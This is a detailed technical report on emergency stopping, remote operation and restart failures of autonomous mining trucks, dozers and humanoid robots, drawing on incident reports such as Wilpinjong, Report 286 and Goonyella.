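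Autonomous haul trucks were still sliding in early 2026, when mines in British Columbia reported five slides in one week, two of which ended in the oncoming lane, according to the Government of British Columbia. Trucks not listed as autonomous also slid that week, and the entries don't include causes or distances driven, so it's impossible to tell from them which kind of truck is more prone to sliding.

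### Blocked roads, burning machines and halted fleets

An emergency stop can leave a machine blocking the only ramp out of an open pit, or an underground tunnel that people need to escape through. A driver who stops in a bad place can usually pull forward a few metres, but a cabless truck can't move until someone restarts it remotely or tows it.

Clearing a stopped truck from the road can also be dangerous. In 2018 an autonomous truck stopped on a ramp in Western Australia, and the mine opened a single lane so that other trucks could pass. A worker who came to move the stopped truck drove it into the path of another one, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick recount. The recovered truck's proximity system was not yet fully working. As far as the record shows, nothing had gone wrong with the original stop, but it had narrowed the road and meant that someone had to go there to move the truck.

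Fire makes it harder to decide whether a machine should stop where it is. At an underground mine in New South Wales, the suppression system on a remote-control loader failed to put out a fire, according to AMSJ. People went to refuge chambers, and the mine let the loader burn itself out. AMSJ doesn't mention a blocked exit, and driving the burning loader further through the mine could have spread the smoke. But a mine should decide in advance where a burning machine is allowed to stop, because nobody may be able to get near it afterwards.

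Stopping a burning machine and cutting its power is often right. In September 2025, shutting off the master switch put out a fire in the resistor box of a haul truck on a ramp, according to the Government of British Columbia. But the MT4400 rolled away because its driver did much the same thing. The outcome depends on whether a brake holds the truck once the power is off, which mine operators need to know before a fire.

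An all-stop multiplies these problems, because every truck stops at once on whatever slope, bend or junction it has reached. At Jimblebar, a loss of network stopped trucks immediately and often caused them to leave their lanes. If, for illustration, hard braking on a wet day gave each truck a 1% chance of leaving its lane, stopping 50 trucks would give about a 40% chance that at least one did. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes another network failure in Western Australia, after which two trucks stopped as intended and workers had to go out and recover them.

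In some emergencies, every machine should still stop. When lightning struck an autonomous truck in 2018 and a tyre exploded, the mine halted all its autonomous trucks and evacuated people from a 400 m exclusion zone. Nobody was hurt. The controller didn't know what would happen next, and moving trucks throughout the pit would have made the evacuation harder. In a smaller emergency, it would usually be better to stop the nearby trucks and hold the others at the next level stretch of their route.

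### Brake hard, brake gently or drive on?

A truck can respond to an emergency in three ways. It can apply full braking force at once. It can make a controlled (category 1) stop, steering and limiting wheel slip as it slows. Or it can drive to a refuge, such as a level bay with a parking hump, and stop there.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate full braking | Somebody is close ahead, or the truck is moving slowly on dry, level ground | The truck skids or leaves its lane |
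| Controlled braking | The truck is on a ramp, a bend or a wet road | The truck travels further, and needs working steering and a sound controller |
| Driving to a refuge | Nobody is in the way, and the truck would block an exit or a busy ramp | The truck keeps moving with a fault, or the refuge is already occupied |

The person who presses the button should decide only that the truck must stop. A surveyor 100 m away can't judge the truck's load, the slope or the tires' grip, and shouldn't have to pick from a menu of braking options. The truck's safety controller has most of that information, or can be given it, so it should set how hard the truck brakes.

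If the controller misclassifies a dry road as wet, the truck will brake too gently and could hit somebody it might otherwise have missed. A complicated controller is also harder to certify than a valve that only has to open. Both points favour a few fixed rules over complex software. For example, the controller could start with controlled braking, and apply the mechanical brakes fully if the truck isn't slowing at a set minimum rate within a second. Neither method will work well on a very slippery ramp, where only a lower speed beforehand would help.

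Driving to a refuge should be a separate command from the emergency stop. Somebody who presses an emergency stop expects the truck to stop, and may step into the road once it seems to be stopping. The control-room operator could send the truck to a refuge when there is time to check the route, and the mine could write rules for when the link has failed. The EU's Machinery Regulation already lets a supervisor move a machine to a safe position. Time is the main constraint. A truck 300 m from a refuge needs 54 seconds to reach it at 20 km/h, which may be acceptable for a blocked filter but too long for a brake fire.

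### Robots that fall when the power goes

A two-legged robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its motors, so unlike a haul truck, it collapses without power. Cutting the power immediately, which is ordinary practice for stopping a fixed factory robot, could drop a two-legged robot onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

According to *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a humanoid's emergency stop must run a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe resting position. Even that won't work from every position. The paper defines a robot as safely stoppable if the fallback controller is likely enough to bring it to a safe position before it falls. A neural network predicts, while the robot works, whether a stop would succeed. A warning is most useful before anyone presses the button, when the robot can still slow down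 or shorten its stride. But the network learns from data, so it could overestimate how stoppable a robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

The difficulty is easy to see if we treat a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum. To come to rest, it must put its support at a point ahead of its centre of mass, at a distance of:

distance ≈ v × √(h / g)

Here v is the robot's speed and h is the height of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s, with h at 0.9 m, the point is 0.3 m ahead. If the robot's foot reaches only 0.15 m ahead, freezing will tip it over, so it has to take another step before stopping.

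*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls for a "constrained" stop, the quickest stop that still lets the robot recover its balance. This stop takes longest when only one foot is on the ground, so a factory should use that case to calculate how far away people must stay. The paper finds that certified parts can monitor the work area and send the stop signal. The obstacle to certification is the robot's balance software, whose failure rate nobody outside the manufacturer has established. Humanoids do not yet have an equivalent of a haul truck's brake valve, which is the last link in the truck's stop chain and has a known failure rate.

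Robots that need active balancing fall outside the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, according to a proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, for a new standard. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a working draft in June 2025 (Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*). By June 2026, ISO had sent a committee draft out for consultation, with several stages left before publication. Work on a parallel European version began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

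ISO's draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and a later part will cover how companies install and use the robots. The draft does not cover the hazards of underground use, so a mine using a walking inspection robot in its tunnels would need further rules. The public abstract doesn't specify how a robot must stop, so it is too early to assume that the final text will require a crouch or any other posture.

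*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared active falling strategies on the G1 humanoid with a collapse at zero motor torque, roughly what a power cut would cause. The collapse produced the highest accelerations and joint forces. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that zero torque was worst on all three of its damage measures. Moving during a fall does not always reduce damage, however, since a controller without special training for falls did worse on two of the three measures than one that held a default pose.

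The largest reported improvement comes from *SafeFall* (2025), which simulated more than 5,000 falls. Its protective controller cut peak contact force by 68.3% and peak joint torque by 78.4% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk until it hit the ground. These figures don't show how much better the controller is than a power cut. All such controllers need power during the fall. Padding works without power, and *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) used simulated falls, including some caused by power loss, to choose its position and thickness.

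Crouching is probably the better way to stop when there is time. Lowering the centre of mass of a 60 kg robot from 0.9 m to 0.4 m cuts the energy of a later fall from about 530 to 235 joules. However, there seem to be fewer measurements of crouching stops than of falls, and the fall experiments above measured only damage to the robot. A fall that doesn't damage the robot's joints could still break a bystander's leg, so for now people need to stay outside the area where it could land.

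## What can a driver do that a remote operator cannot?

A driver who meets trouble on a haul road has to notice the danger, decide what to do, work the controls and move the truck out of the way. When nobody is on board, the driving software does some of this and people elsewhere do the rest. A remote operator can press a stop button about as quickly as a driver can press a pedal. The bigger differences are in what the operator knows at that moment and what anyone can do with the truck afterwards.

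| Task | Driver on board | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees, hears and feels the road, but has blind spots and may be looking the wrong way | Sees camera pictures and data, often in detail for only one machine at a time |
| Deciding | Knows one truck and the road just ahead | Can see where every tracked machine is, but relies on other people to report the state of the road |
| Acting | Uses the pedals and steering wheel directly | Selects the right machine, then sends a command over the network |
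| Recovering the machine | Drives it away if it still runs | Drives it by camera if the radio works; otherwise somebody has to go there |

### Driving by camera

In teleoperation, cameras film the machine's surroundings, a computer compresses the pictures, and a radio link carries them to the operator's screen. The operator's commands travel back over the same link. Every step takes time, so the operator sees where the machine was a moment ago, and the machine responds a moment after the operator moves the lever. Compared with a driver on board, this adds a distance of roughly:

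extra distance ≈ speed × (picture delay + command delay)

Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the remote operator and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the machine. Compared with a machine that has a driver on board, one moving at 5 km/h travels an extra 0.6 m before it responds, and one moving at 40 km/h travels an extra 4.4 m. The shorter distance hardly matters for a dozer pushing earth in the open, but it could send a loader into a tunnel wall.

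Delay also makes steering harder. The operator turns the machine, sees no change on the screen, turns it further and then has to correct for turning too far. Many operators make a small movement and wait for the picture to catch up, which is safe but slow. A varying delay is harder to handle than a steady one because the operator can't learn to allow for it.

For these reasons, teleoperation suits slow work best. More than 50 mines have installed semi-autonomous underground loaders since 2006, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. The operator fills the bucket remotely, using a camera, and the loader then drives itself to the dumping point and back.

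At Northparkes, an Australian metal mine, the remote operators of these loaders lacked several cues that a driver has. They couldn't easily tell when the wheels were spinning. Wheelspin damaged the wheels, so the system's designers added a slip sensor that changes the colour of the wheels on a diagram. Operators also kept hitting the tunnel walls, and the designers used the loader's laser scanners to warn them and, if necessary, to apply the brakes. The camera picture shakes when the bucket touches the ground, which is a useful cue that the designers hadn't planned.

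More information does not always help a remote operator. The Northparkes operators left the loaders' microphones off because the noise annoyed them more than it helped. They also received so many trivial fault messages that at least one operator failed to react to a critical one. The mine then cut the number of alarms.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes a long trial that gave dozer teleoperators different combinations of pictures, sound and motion. Picture quality had the largest effect on performance, and reproducing the dozer's motion added no further benefit. A mine that teleoperates dozers should therefore probably buy cameras before a moving seat. The trial was designed around bulk pushing at surface coal mines, so it is weak evidence about haul trucks, whose drivers may feel a slippery road before they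 can see it.

The controls can cause mistakes too. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a drill workstation with a wireless Xbox controller whose buttons do different things in each of three modes. Most upward movements of the drill use one direction on the controller, but raising the mast uses the opposite direction. An operator who forgets the current mode, or the exception, could move the wrong part of the machine. An emergency stop needs its own button that does the same thing in every mode.

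Teleoperation can be worthwhile even when the remote operator performs worse than a driver. At the mines Haight and Burgess-Limerick studied, remote operators put less rock in each bucket on average, but the loaders moved more rock overall because they could keep working through blasting and shift changes.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

The Northparkes crews found that one person could control four loaders but got too tired, so they settled on three. One operator can supervise up to four semi-autonomous dozers, although operators at one site started with two and worked up. For driverless haul trucks, a controller interviewed at one Australian mine gave an average of 25 per person, and CiDi gives a figure of around 100.

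These ratios differ so much because a loader operator has to fill every bucket, while a truck controller steps in only when a truck needs help. The number of trucks one controller can safely handle therefore depends on how often they need help and how long each case takes.

A simple queueing model shows how quickly the work can build up. Suppose each truck needs help twice an hour, each case takes one minute on average, and both vary randomly. If b is the share of the time the controller is busy, a truck waits on average:

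average wait = average handling time × b / (1 − b)

| Trucks per controller | Share of time busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 14 minutes |

Adding three trucks to a group of 25 nearly triples the wait. With 30 trucks, the calls would take up the controller's whole hour and the backlog would keep growing. A controller could handle 100 trucks with the same workload as 25 only if each truck needed help once every two hours. Real calls also come in bursts, because rain or a network fault affects many trucks at once, so waits during those bursts would be longer than the model predicts.

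A stop request should go to the front of this queue, but the controller first has to hear it and recognise that it is urgent. Controllers answer radio calls, telephone calls and people in the room, and callers in the field can't tell whether the controller is already busy. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller get frustrated when a second radio call arrived while he was still handling the first in the software. He had to ask the second caller to repeat the request.

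Some controllers are also exhausted. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a controller from Pascoe's thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), who said of the workload, "it doesn't stop; it's relentless". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that a researcher who visited several control rooms saw controllers work for up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break. Often nobody was available to replace them.

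### The Wilpinjong collision

On 27 May 2019, a Caterpillar D11T dozer with nobody on board reversed into a manned excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The dozer had a complete cab, unlike the cabless machines this report covers.

The mine's dozers pushed rock along parallel strips called slots. For each slot, an operator in a trailer drove the first push by remote control, and the dozer then repeated the push by itself up to 12 times. A trainee was running three dozers that day, with an experienced operator supervising. The main screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer, and a side panel showed two smaller views from each of the others.

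The excavator was working behind the slots, clearing loose rock from the foot of the highwall, the steep face at the edge of the pit. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes how several safeguards were missing at the same time:

- The excavator's tracking unit didn't work because of a damaged sensor, so neither the dozers nor their operator could see its position.
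- The windrow that should have separated the excavator from the dozers stopped short of slot 16.
- Nobody had reset the camera that gave an overview of the area, and its picture shared a screen with another system.
- The excavator operator had discussed the afternoon's work with the dozer operators after lunch, but nobody mentioned where each dozer was. He believed that all three had moved to the southern end.

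At about 1.40 pm, the excavator passed the end of the windrow and entered slot 16, where a dozer was reversing to start its next push. The trainee had been watching a second dozer and had just switched to a third to find out why it had stopped. The reversing dozer hit the excavator and shoved it about 1.5 m sideways into the base of the highwall, then hit it several more times as it kept driving toward its programmed position. The control system stopped the dozer after its tracks had slipped for five seconds, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

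The excavator operator tried to radio for help, but other radio traffic blocked the call. By the time he had changed channels and reached the dozer operator, the dozer had already stopped. The excavator operator was uninjured, but the collision had damaged his ladder and he needed help to get down. Before he was helped down, the mine switched the dozer to manual so that someone could drive it away, which was the only time its cab was useful.

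A driver in the dozer might also have failed to see the excavator, because the piled rock that hid the dozers from the excavator operator could have blocked the driver's view too. But a driver would almost certainly have felt the first impact and stopped well before 14 seconds had passed. The dozer's control system reacted only to the slipping tracks, and the trainee was looking at another machine.

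It would be unfair to put most of the blame on the trainee. The side panel showed images from the reversing dozer, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that people are very poor at watching for rare events, and they consider it entirely understandable that someone busy with a fault on another dozer missed this one. The mine's risk assessment had identified collision avoidance as a possible safeguard, but the mine had decided it wasn't reasonably practicable.

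### The remedies

After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that shares its position with the dozers. An alert sounds when a dozer comes within 25 m of the excavator's centre of rotation, and the dozer stops at 20 m. A dozer also stops if the excavator enters its active slot. These stops work whether the dozer is driving itself or an operator is driving it remotely, and they don't depend on anyone looking at the right screen.

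The mine also introduced a portable device that stops every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 m. Everyone who enters the dozers' area must carry one, and the mine keeps a register of who has them. With this device, the excavator operator could have pressed a button at the first impact instead of searching for a free radio channel. If pressing it had taken him three seconds, the dozer would have stopped about 11 seconds sooner, not counting the system's own delay.

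New procedures require manned machines to stay at least two slots away from a working dozer, and require a conversation with the dozer operator whenever a machine enters or leaves. The overview camera now has its own screen.

The most questionable change is that the mine no longer needs windrows in the dozers' area. The old windrow was an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often, and it failed on the day. But a windrow, as a bank of earth, doesn't need a working sensor, and a broken sensor was one reason nobody could see the excavator. The mine checks the new systems before work starts, which makes a fault less likely to go unnoticed but can't prevent one that develops during the shift.

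### Why a safety override needs limits

The new system also has an override that suspends an active proximity stop for 30 seconds so that an operator can drive the dozer clear by remote control. Without it, a dozer that has stopped at the 20 m boundary may be unable to leave.

During those 30 seconds, the mine relies on the operator's judgement in place of a safeguard it installed because an operator had missed something. The time limit means nobody can switch off the protection and forget to turn it back on, but 30 seconds is long enough for a collision. If the excavator's body extends 6 m from its centre, for example, the dozer has 14 m to travel from the boundary, which takes 17 seconds at 3 km/h. The time limit alone would prevent contact only if the dozer moved at less than 1.7 km/h.

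An override should therefore restrict movement as well as time. It could let the dozer move only away from the excavator, at a crawl, and with the excavator operator's agreement. It should apply to one dozer and leave the portable stop working, so that the person in danger can still overrule the remote operator. The regulator's account mentions only the time limit, so the system may or may not have these other restrictions. The mine should also count how often operators use the override. Pressing the button again every 30 seconds would make it routine, and frequent use would suggest that the boundaries are in the wrong place.

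Haul truck controllers face a similar choice when a truck stops for an obstacle. Pascoe (2023) lists clearing detected objects among the tasks that automation leaves to people. The object may be harmless, and if controllers never cleared any, stopped trucks would soon accumulate in the pit. But at Jimblebar, some trucks reversed over windrows that surveyors hadn't added to the mine's digital map. The trucks had detected the windrows but continued after someone overrode the detection. The path could look clear to the person at the screen because the windrows weren't on the map, but a driver could have checked the mirror.

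A remote operator should clear an obstacle only after seeing it on camera or hearing about it from somebody nearby. If neither is possible, the truck should stay where it is. The lost production is acceptable because there is no driver who can look.

### Reading another driver's intentions

On the night of 16 August 2014, an autonomous truck at Jimblebar turned across the path of an oncoming manned water cart. The control room had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and make a loop to end up beneath an excavator's bucket. The intersection existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground.

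WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* (Report 226) describes a crash in which the cart's driver didn't know that the truck was about to turn. The driver tried to swerve on realising this. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries.

Two drivers could have avoided this in several ways. The truck driver would probably have seen the cart's lights and waited, or announced the turn by radio. The cart driver might have noticed the truck slowing and asked where it was going. None of this is certain, since drivers also turn in front of each other, but each would have had a chance to correct the other's mistake. The control-room operator had given the truck its route but did not have a driver's view of the road.

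The cart had a screen that displayed the truck's planned path, but a driver has to look at it at the right moment and understand it while still watching the road. In another case, a light vehicle driver approaching an intersection couldn't find the truck's path on the screen and was zooming out when the truck turned towards the vehicle. They stopped 5 to 10 m apart. A screen mounted between the front seats distracted a third driver.

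Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 autonomous truck incidents in Western Australia's public summaries from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle entered the path assigned to a truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. The summaries don't include the hours the trucks worked, so we can't tell from them whether manned trucks do better.

Some drivers may instead trust the trucks too much. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 m from an autonomous truck that had braked for it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver expected the truck to stop. Relying on that could have been fatal on a wet road.

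Driverless trucks have far less trouble with each other because the control system lets only one truck at a time use a stretch of road. At Jimblebar, manned trucks failed to give way 74 times in the period that Pascoe and colleagues studied, while driverless trucks never failed to give way to one another. The trucks communicate less well with people. A plain signal on the truck, such as an indicator that comes on well before a turn, could help because drivers wouldn't have to take their eyes off the road. It wouldn't replace the signs that were missing at the intersection.

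### Are driverless trucks safer anyway?

The best-known evidence for driverless trucks is the fall of more than 90% in the rate of haul truck incidents at the Jimblebar mine. Pascoe and colleagues examined the mine's incident records for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when it changed from manned to driverless haulage. They identified 998 haul truck incidents from the descriptions and divided each year's count by the hours driven. The rate fell from about 590 incidents per million hours to 51.

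The study has no control group, and other changes at the mine could have contributed to the 90% fall. Nearly all of that fall came in a single year, since the rate first rose to 858 and was still 540 in 2017. The study also relies on what people chose to report and how they filed it. For example, many driverless truck incidents appeared under "financial" rather than "safety", and the researchers found them only after widening their search.

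The difference between the two kinds of truck was much smaller. Over the whole period, manned trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, about a tenth fewer. Both rates are higher than the combined rate for any single year, which is impossible if they are based on the same incidents and hours. At least some of the published rates must therefore be wrong or calculated on a different basis, and the 90% figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how much safer a driverless truck is.

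In 190 of the 432 driverless incidents, a truck left its lane, and in 135 the system detected a possible collision. A driver who brakes for a pickup wouldn't normally file a report, so the driverless total includes many events that would go uncounted on a manned truck. Injuries are easier to compare. Drivers of manned trucks had 136 injuries, often to the back, neck or shoulders, while technicians working on driverless trucks had only three. The two groups of trucks worked broadly similar hours, according to the study, so the difference is too large to dismiss.

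Company figures also favour automation. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that Rio Tinto recorded about 0.27 collision near misses involving trucks per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. BHP said that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without autonomous trucks. Both comparisons are between different mines, and most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, so roads, training and reporting habits could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of Rio Tinto's tenfold difference.

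Driverless haulage therefore very likely reduces both injuries and collisions. The improvement comes from the whole system, including trucks that keep to reserved stretches of road and have nobody on board to hurt. These studies don't show that a remote operator handles an emergency better than a driver, because none of them compared the two in the same emergency.

### A driver who didn't use the brake

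A driver on board doesn't guarantee that the truck will brake properly. In December 2021, a loaded haul truck at the Maules Creek coal mine in New South Wales came around a bend at about 35 km/h. A light vehicle carrying two people had stopped at an intersection about 65 m ahead. The driver of the truck applied the retarder but not the service brake, then steered into a windrow. The truck missed the light vehicle by less than a metre.

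The NSW Resources Regulator's *Near collision between haul truck and light vehicle at Maules Creek Mine* (2023) gives stopping distances for the same model of truck, including the driver's reaction time. At 30 km/h, the truck needed 47.5 m with the retarder alone and 31.5 m with both brakes. At 35 km/h, it needed 65.6 m with the retarder alone, almost exactly the distance available. Nobody tested both brakes at that speed, but simple scaling suggests about 43 m, which would have left more than 20 m to spare.

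The driver told investigators that he hadn't thought to use the service brake. The mine had trained him to use it only in emergencies and had never let him practise above 8 km/h, because it feared injuries and damage to the truck. He had also been looking at another truck, a busy dump and a rock on the road. That training would not have kept driving software from using the brake. Its sensors might have been no better than the driver at seeing past the high windrow on the bend, but a position signal from the light vehicle could have shown where that vehicle was.

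The driver probably prevented the collision by steering into the windrow, which a remote operator watching several trucks could hardly have done in time. A remote operator who has only clicked through the all-stop in a classroom may also hesitate in an emergency, as this driver did. Maules Creek has since added simulated use of the service brake to its practical training. Control rooms should rehearse their stops too, including for emergencies involving a truck that isn't on the main screen.

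A planned international standard, ISO 25366, may offer a more systematic way to make such comparisons. It would set out a method for using established human-factors techniques to assess automated systems that replace or assist the operators of earth-moving machines. Such techniques could include timing how long people take to notice a fault, or counting how often they choose the wrong control. The standard was still a working draft in mid-2026, and its public abstract sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that existing guidance pays too little attention to how people and automation work together, a gap the standard could fill.

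### Recovering a cabless machine when the radio fails

A network failure that began with a faulty communications trailer stranded two autonomous trucks in Western Australia, according to AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks*. Because the trucks had cabs, the mine could send operators to drive them away, although both trucks moved unexpectedly as the operators tried to board. Nobody can board and drive a cabless truck, and a control room that has lost contact with it can't drive it by camera either.

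The published accounts of recoveries seem to involve only trucks with cabs, so the following steps are based on how the machines work. The recovery crew must first make sure the truck will stay still. Without a radio link, the control room can't confirm the truck's mode, so the crew must rely on the lamp on the truck and a physical control they can reach from the ground. On a slope, they should also chock the wheels before anybody works near them.

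It is then usually easiest to bring the network to the truck, for example by towing a replacement communications trailer within range. This doesn't help if the fault is in the truck's own radio, but if only the mine's network has failed, the truck can then drive itself away or the control room can teleoperate it.

The next option is a local controller, either a handheld unit with its own direct radio link or a control box that plugs into the truck with a cable. A cable works even if every radio on the truck has failed, but it keeps the operator close to a very large moving machine. The cable should be long enough for the operator to stay out of the truck's path, and the truck should move only at walking pace and only while someone holds down a button. Both methods need working brakes and steering, and enough power to run them.

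If none of this works, the crew has to tow the truck. To move it, they must release its spring-applied parking brakes, either mechanically or with an outside supply of oil or air, and those brakes then no longer hold the truck. A truck that weighs 200 tonnes loaded pulls downhill on a 10% ramp with a force equal to the weight of about 20 tonnes. The towing machine must be able to hold that load, and the crew must connect it before they release the brakes. A truck without power may also be hard to steer, and nobody can sit on board to help.

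The return of the radio signal can also be dangerous. Mining Monthly reported that the excavator operator in the Goonyella collision was on the way back to the cab when communications returned. A recovery crew should therefore keep a stranded truck isolated at the machine until everyone is clear, even if the control room reports that the network is working again.

A buyer can test most of this before the first truck arrives at the mine. The supplier should demonstrate a recovery with the truck fully loaded, on a ramp and with its radios switched off, using only the people and equipment the mine will have on a night shift.

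## How have interlocks and restart controls failed?

The controls on a driverless machine can fail in three ways. The machine can keep moving when it should stop. It can stop properly but move again before people nearby expect it to, so a truck that has stopped safely can still kill someone walking up to it. It can also fail to show people whether it is able to move while it is stationary.

Restart failures seem to be fairly rare. More than half of the autonomous truck incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick found in Western Australia's public summaries involved a manned vehicle entering the truck's path or a loss of traction. But restarts are unusually dangerous, because people on foot normally go near a haul truck only after it has stopped.

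### Report 286: two trucks that had never lost contact

The most detailed public account of a restart failure is DMIRS's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), also known as Report 286. DMIRS was then Western Australia's mine-safety regulator. The near miss happened on 29 December 2019, in this order:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage for the autonomous trucks failed, and part of the pit lost its network.
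2. Manned vehicles in the area lost contact with the system, which kept a "safety bubble" around each of them.
3. Two autonomous trucks stopped because of these bubbles. They were in "exception" mode, in which a truck holds itself on its brakes until the cause of the stop goes away.
4. Staff believed that the trucks had lost contact and could not resume, so the mine sent two operators to drive them away.
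5. Because of the same belief, somebody gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area, which removed their bubbles.
6. The operators were about to board when the last vehicle was deactivated. Nothing now held the trucks, so they returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.
7. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved aside as the second truck drove past.

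The safety bubble is a sensible precaution, because a pickup that has stopped reporting its position could soon be hundreds of metres away. Deactivating the pickup makes the system stop accounting for it, which is harmless if the pickup is parked in a workshop. In this case, deactivating it also acted as a start command for two trucks, and nobody involved seems to have realised that.

The regulator later established that neither truck had lost contact. But the operators would have been in danger even if the trucks had lost contact, as the staff believed, because a truck may start moving when its signal returns.

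### The faults that the regulator named

| Fault | What DMIRS found | What it asked mines to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | The trucks were in exception mode, which is unsafe to approach, and not suspended | Define the states in which people may approach a truck |
| Indicator | The operators did not observe the trucks' mode lights | Make safe states recognisable in the field |
| Training | People did not clearly understand what the trucks do in each mode | Train and assess staff, and watch them do the task |
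| Override | Staff could override functions designed as critical safety controls | Assess the risks wherever staff may override a control |
| Network | The communications network had limited redundancy | Put robust networks in place |
| Detection | The trucks did not detect a person about to board | Consider moving trucks by remote driving or "follow me" operation |

The last remedy doesn't directly address the fault beside it. Remote driving and "follow me" operation, in which a truck follows a guide vehicle, reduce the need to board but don't help the truck detect someone who walks up to it anyway. DMIRS did not call for boarding sensors.

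The indicator fault is hard to judge. The operators should have checked the lights, but a light is useful only if it distinguishes exception mode from suspended mode. The colours ISO recommends distinguish manual from autonomous operation. A trained operator who saw a blue lamp on a truck in exception mode would know to stay away, but couldn't tell from the lamp when the truck had become safe to approach.

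DMIRS also suspected that earlier communication problems had made the operators less alert to the danger. If trucks lose contact every few days and nothing bad happens, people get used to walking up to a stopped truck.

This near miss began with a broken trailer, but the trucks did what their designers intended, so testing each truck separately would probably not have revealed the problem. Haight and Burgess-Limerick treat it as an example of harm that can arise without any component failing, which is only partly right because the trailer had failed.

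They recommend adding methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines each control action to identify when it would be dangerous. Applied to "deactivate a vehicle", the analysis should show that the action is dangerous when the vehicle's bubble is the only thing holding a truck and someone is standing near that truck. The control system could then warn the controller or refuse the command until the truck has a separate hold.

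### Goonyella: the signal came back

At the Goonyella coal mine in August 2023, the return of the network alone set a truck moving. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate reported the incident that October in item 3 of its *Incident periodical* (2023), without naming the mine. Australia's Mining Monthly identified the mine and reported that the truck was a Caterpillar in autonomous mode.

The truck was already in position near the excavator when communications failed. The excavator operator rested the bucket on the ground and left the cab. As the operator returned, communications came back and the truck began reversing towards the excavator. The operator couldn't move the boom out of the way in time, and the collision damaged the cylinder that moves the excavator's arm.

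At Goonyella, the truck stopped for a cause that later disappeared, and the excavator operator had no warning of when the cause would disappear. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had mistaken one mode for another.

The Queensland notice lists possible remedies as questions for mines to discuss, including whether an alarm sounds before start-up. An alarm would probably have helped a little, since the horns in Western Australia gave both operators time to react, but a person halfway up an excavator's ladder can't move the boom even after hearing a horn.

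Another question in the notice is whether the control room must speak to operators on the circuit before a restart. Requiring this call is a better safeguard because the truck would stay still until the excavator operator was ready. However, the call takes time, and a busy radio channel can block it.

Another suggestion is for the excavator to detect when its operator isn't in the seat. But if a seat switch released the truck as soon as the operator sat down, the truck could start reversing while the bucket was still on the ground, so the operator should also have to press a button to confirm that the excavator is ready.

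### Christmas Creek: two accounts of one collision

On the night of 11 February 2019, an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia reversed into a parked autonomous truck. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG* cites press reports that the back corner of the moving truck hit the parked truck's cab. Fortescue said the truck was moving slowly and that nobody was hurt or at risk.

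*Not so autonomous*, a report on Mining.com, says the collision is "believed" to have followed a Wi-Fi dropout. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a fuller account from The West Australian, in which the truck stopped when it lost contact. When the signal returned, its laser scanner reportedly detected the parked truck and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed anyway.

Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said within days that the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Burton reported for Reuters that the company was still investigating at the time and declined to comment directly on The West Australian's report. Burton added that the newspaper cited no sources for its claim that the truck had reversed.

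The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Gaines may have considered the Wi-Fi network separate from the autonomous system, or the investigation may have been pointing to human error. A dropout can't fully explain the collision, because a truck that has stopped and detected an obstacle should stay stopped after the signal returns. Somebody may have cleared the obstacle from the control room, or the truck may have lost sight of it. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that trucks' object detection works poorly in reverse and that this has caused collisions, but they did not link this to Christmas Creek.

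Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that there was clearly some kind of error involving Wi-Fi, but the evidence doesn't support that much certainty because their detail comes from the same press account. The regulator said it would review Fortescue's internal report, but in its own one-sentence public summary it said only that a truck reversed into a parked one. Christmas Creek is therefore a possible restart failure, and much weaker evidence than Goonyella or Report 286.

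### Would a restart rule have prevented these cases?

ISO 17757's rule that an operator must intervene before a restart applies only to stops that a person has ordered, and nobody is known to have ordered one in any of these cases.

| Case | What stopped the truck | What let it move | Did somebody order the restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 286 | Safety bubbles around vehicles that had lost contact | Deactivation of the last vehicle | No, but a person's action caused it |
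| Goonyella | Loss of communications | The return of communications | Apparently not |
| Christmas Creek, in the press account | Loss of Wi-Fi | Unknown | Unknown |

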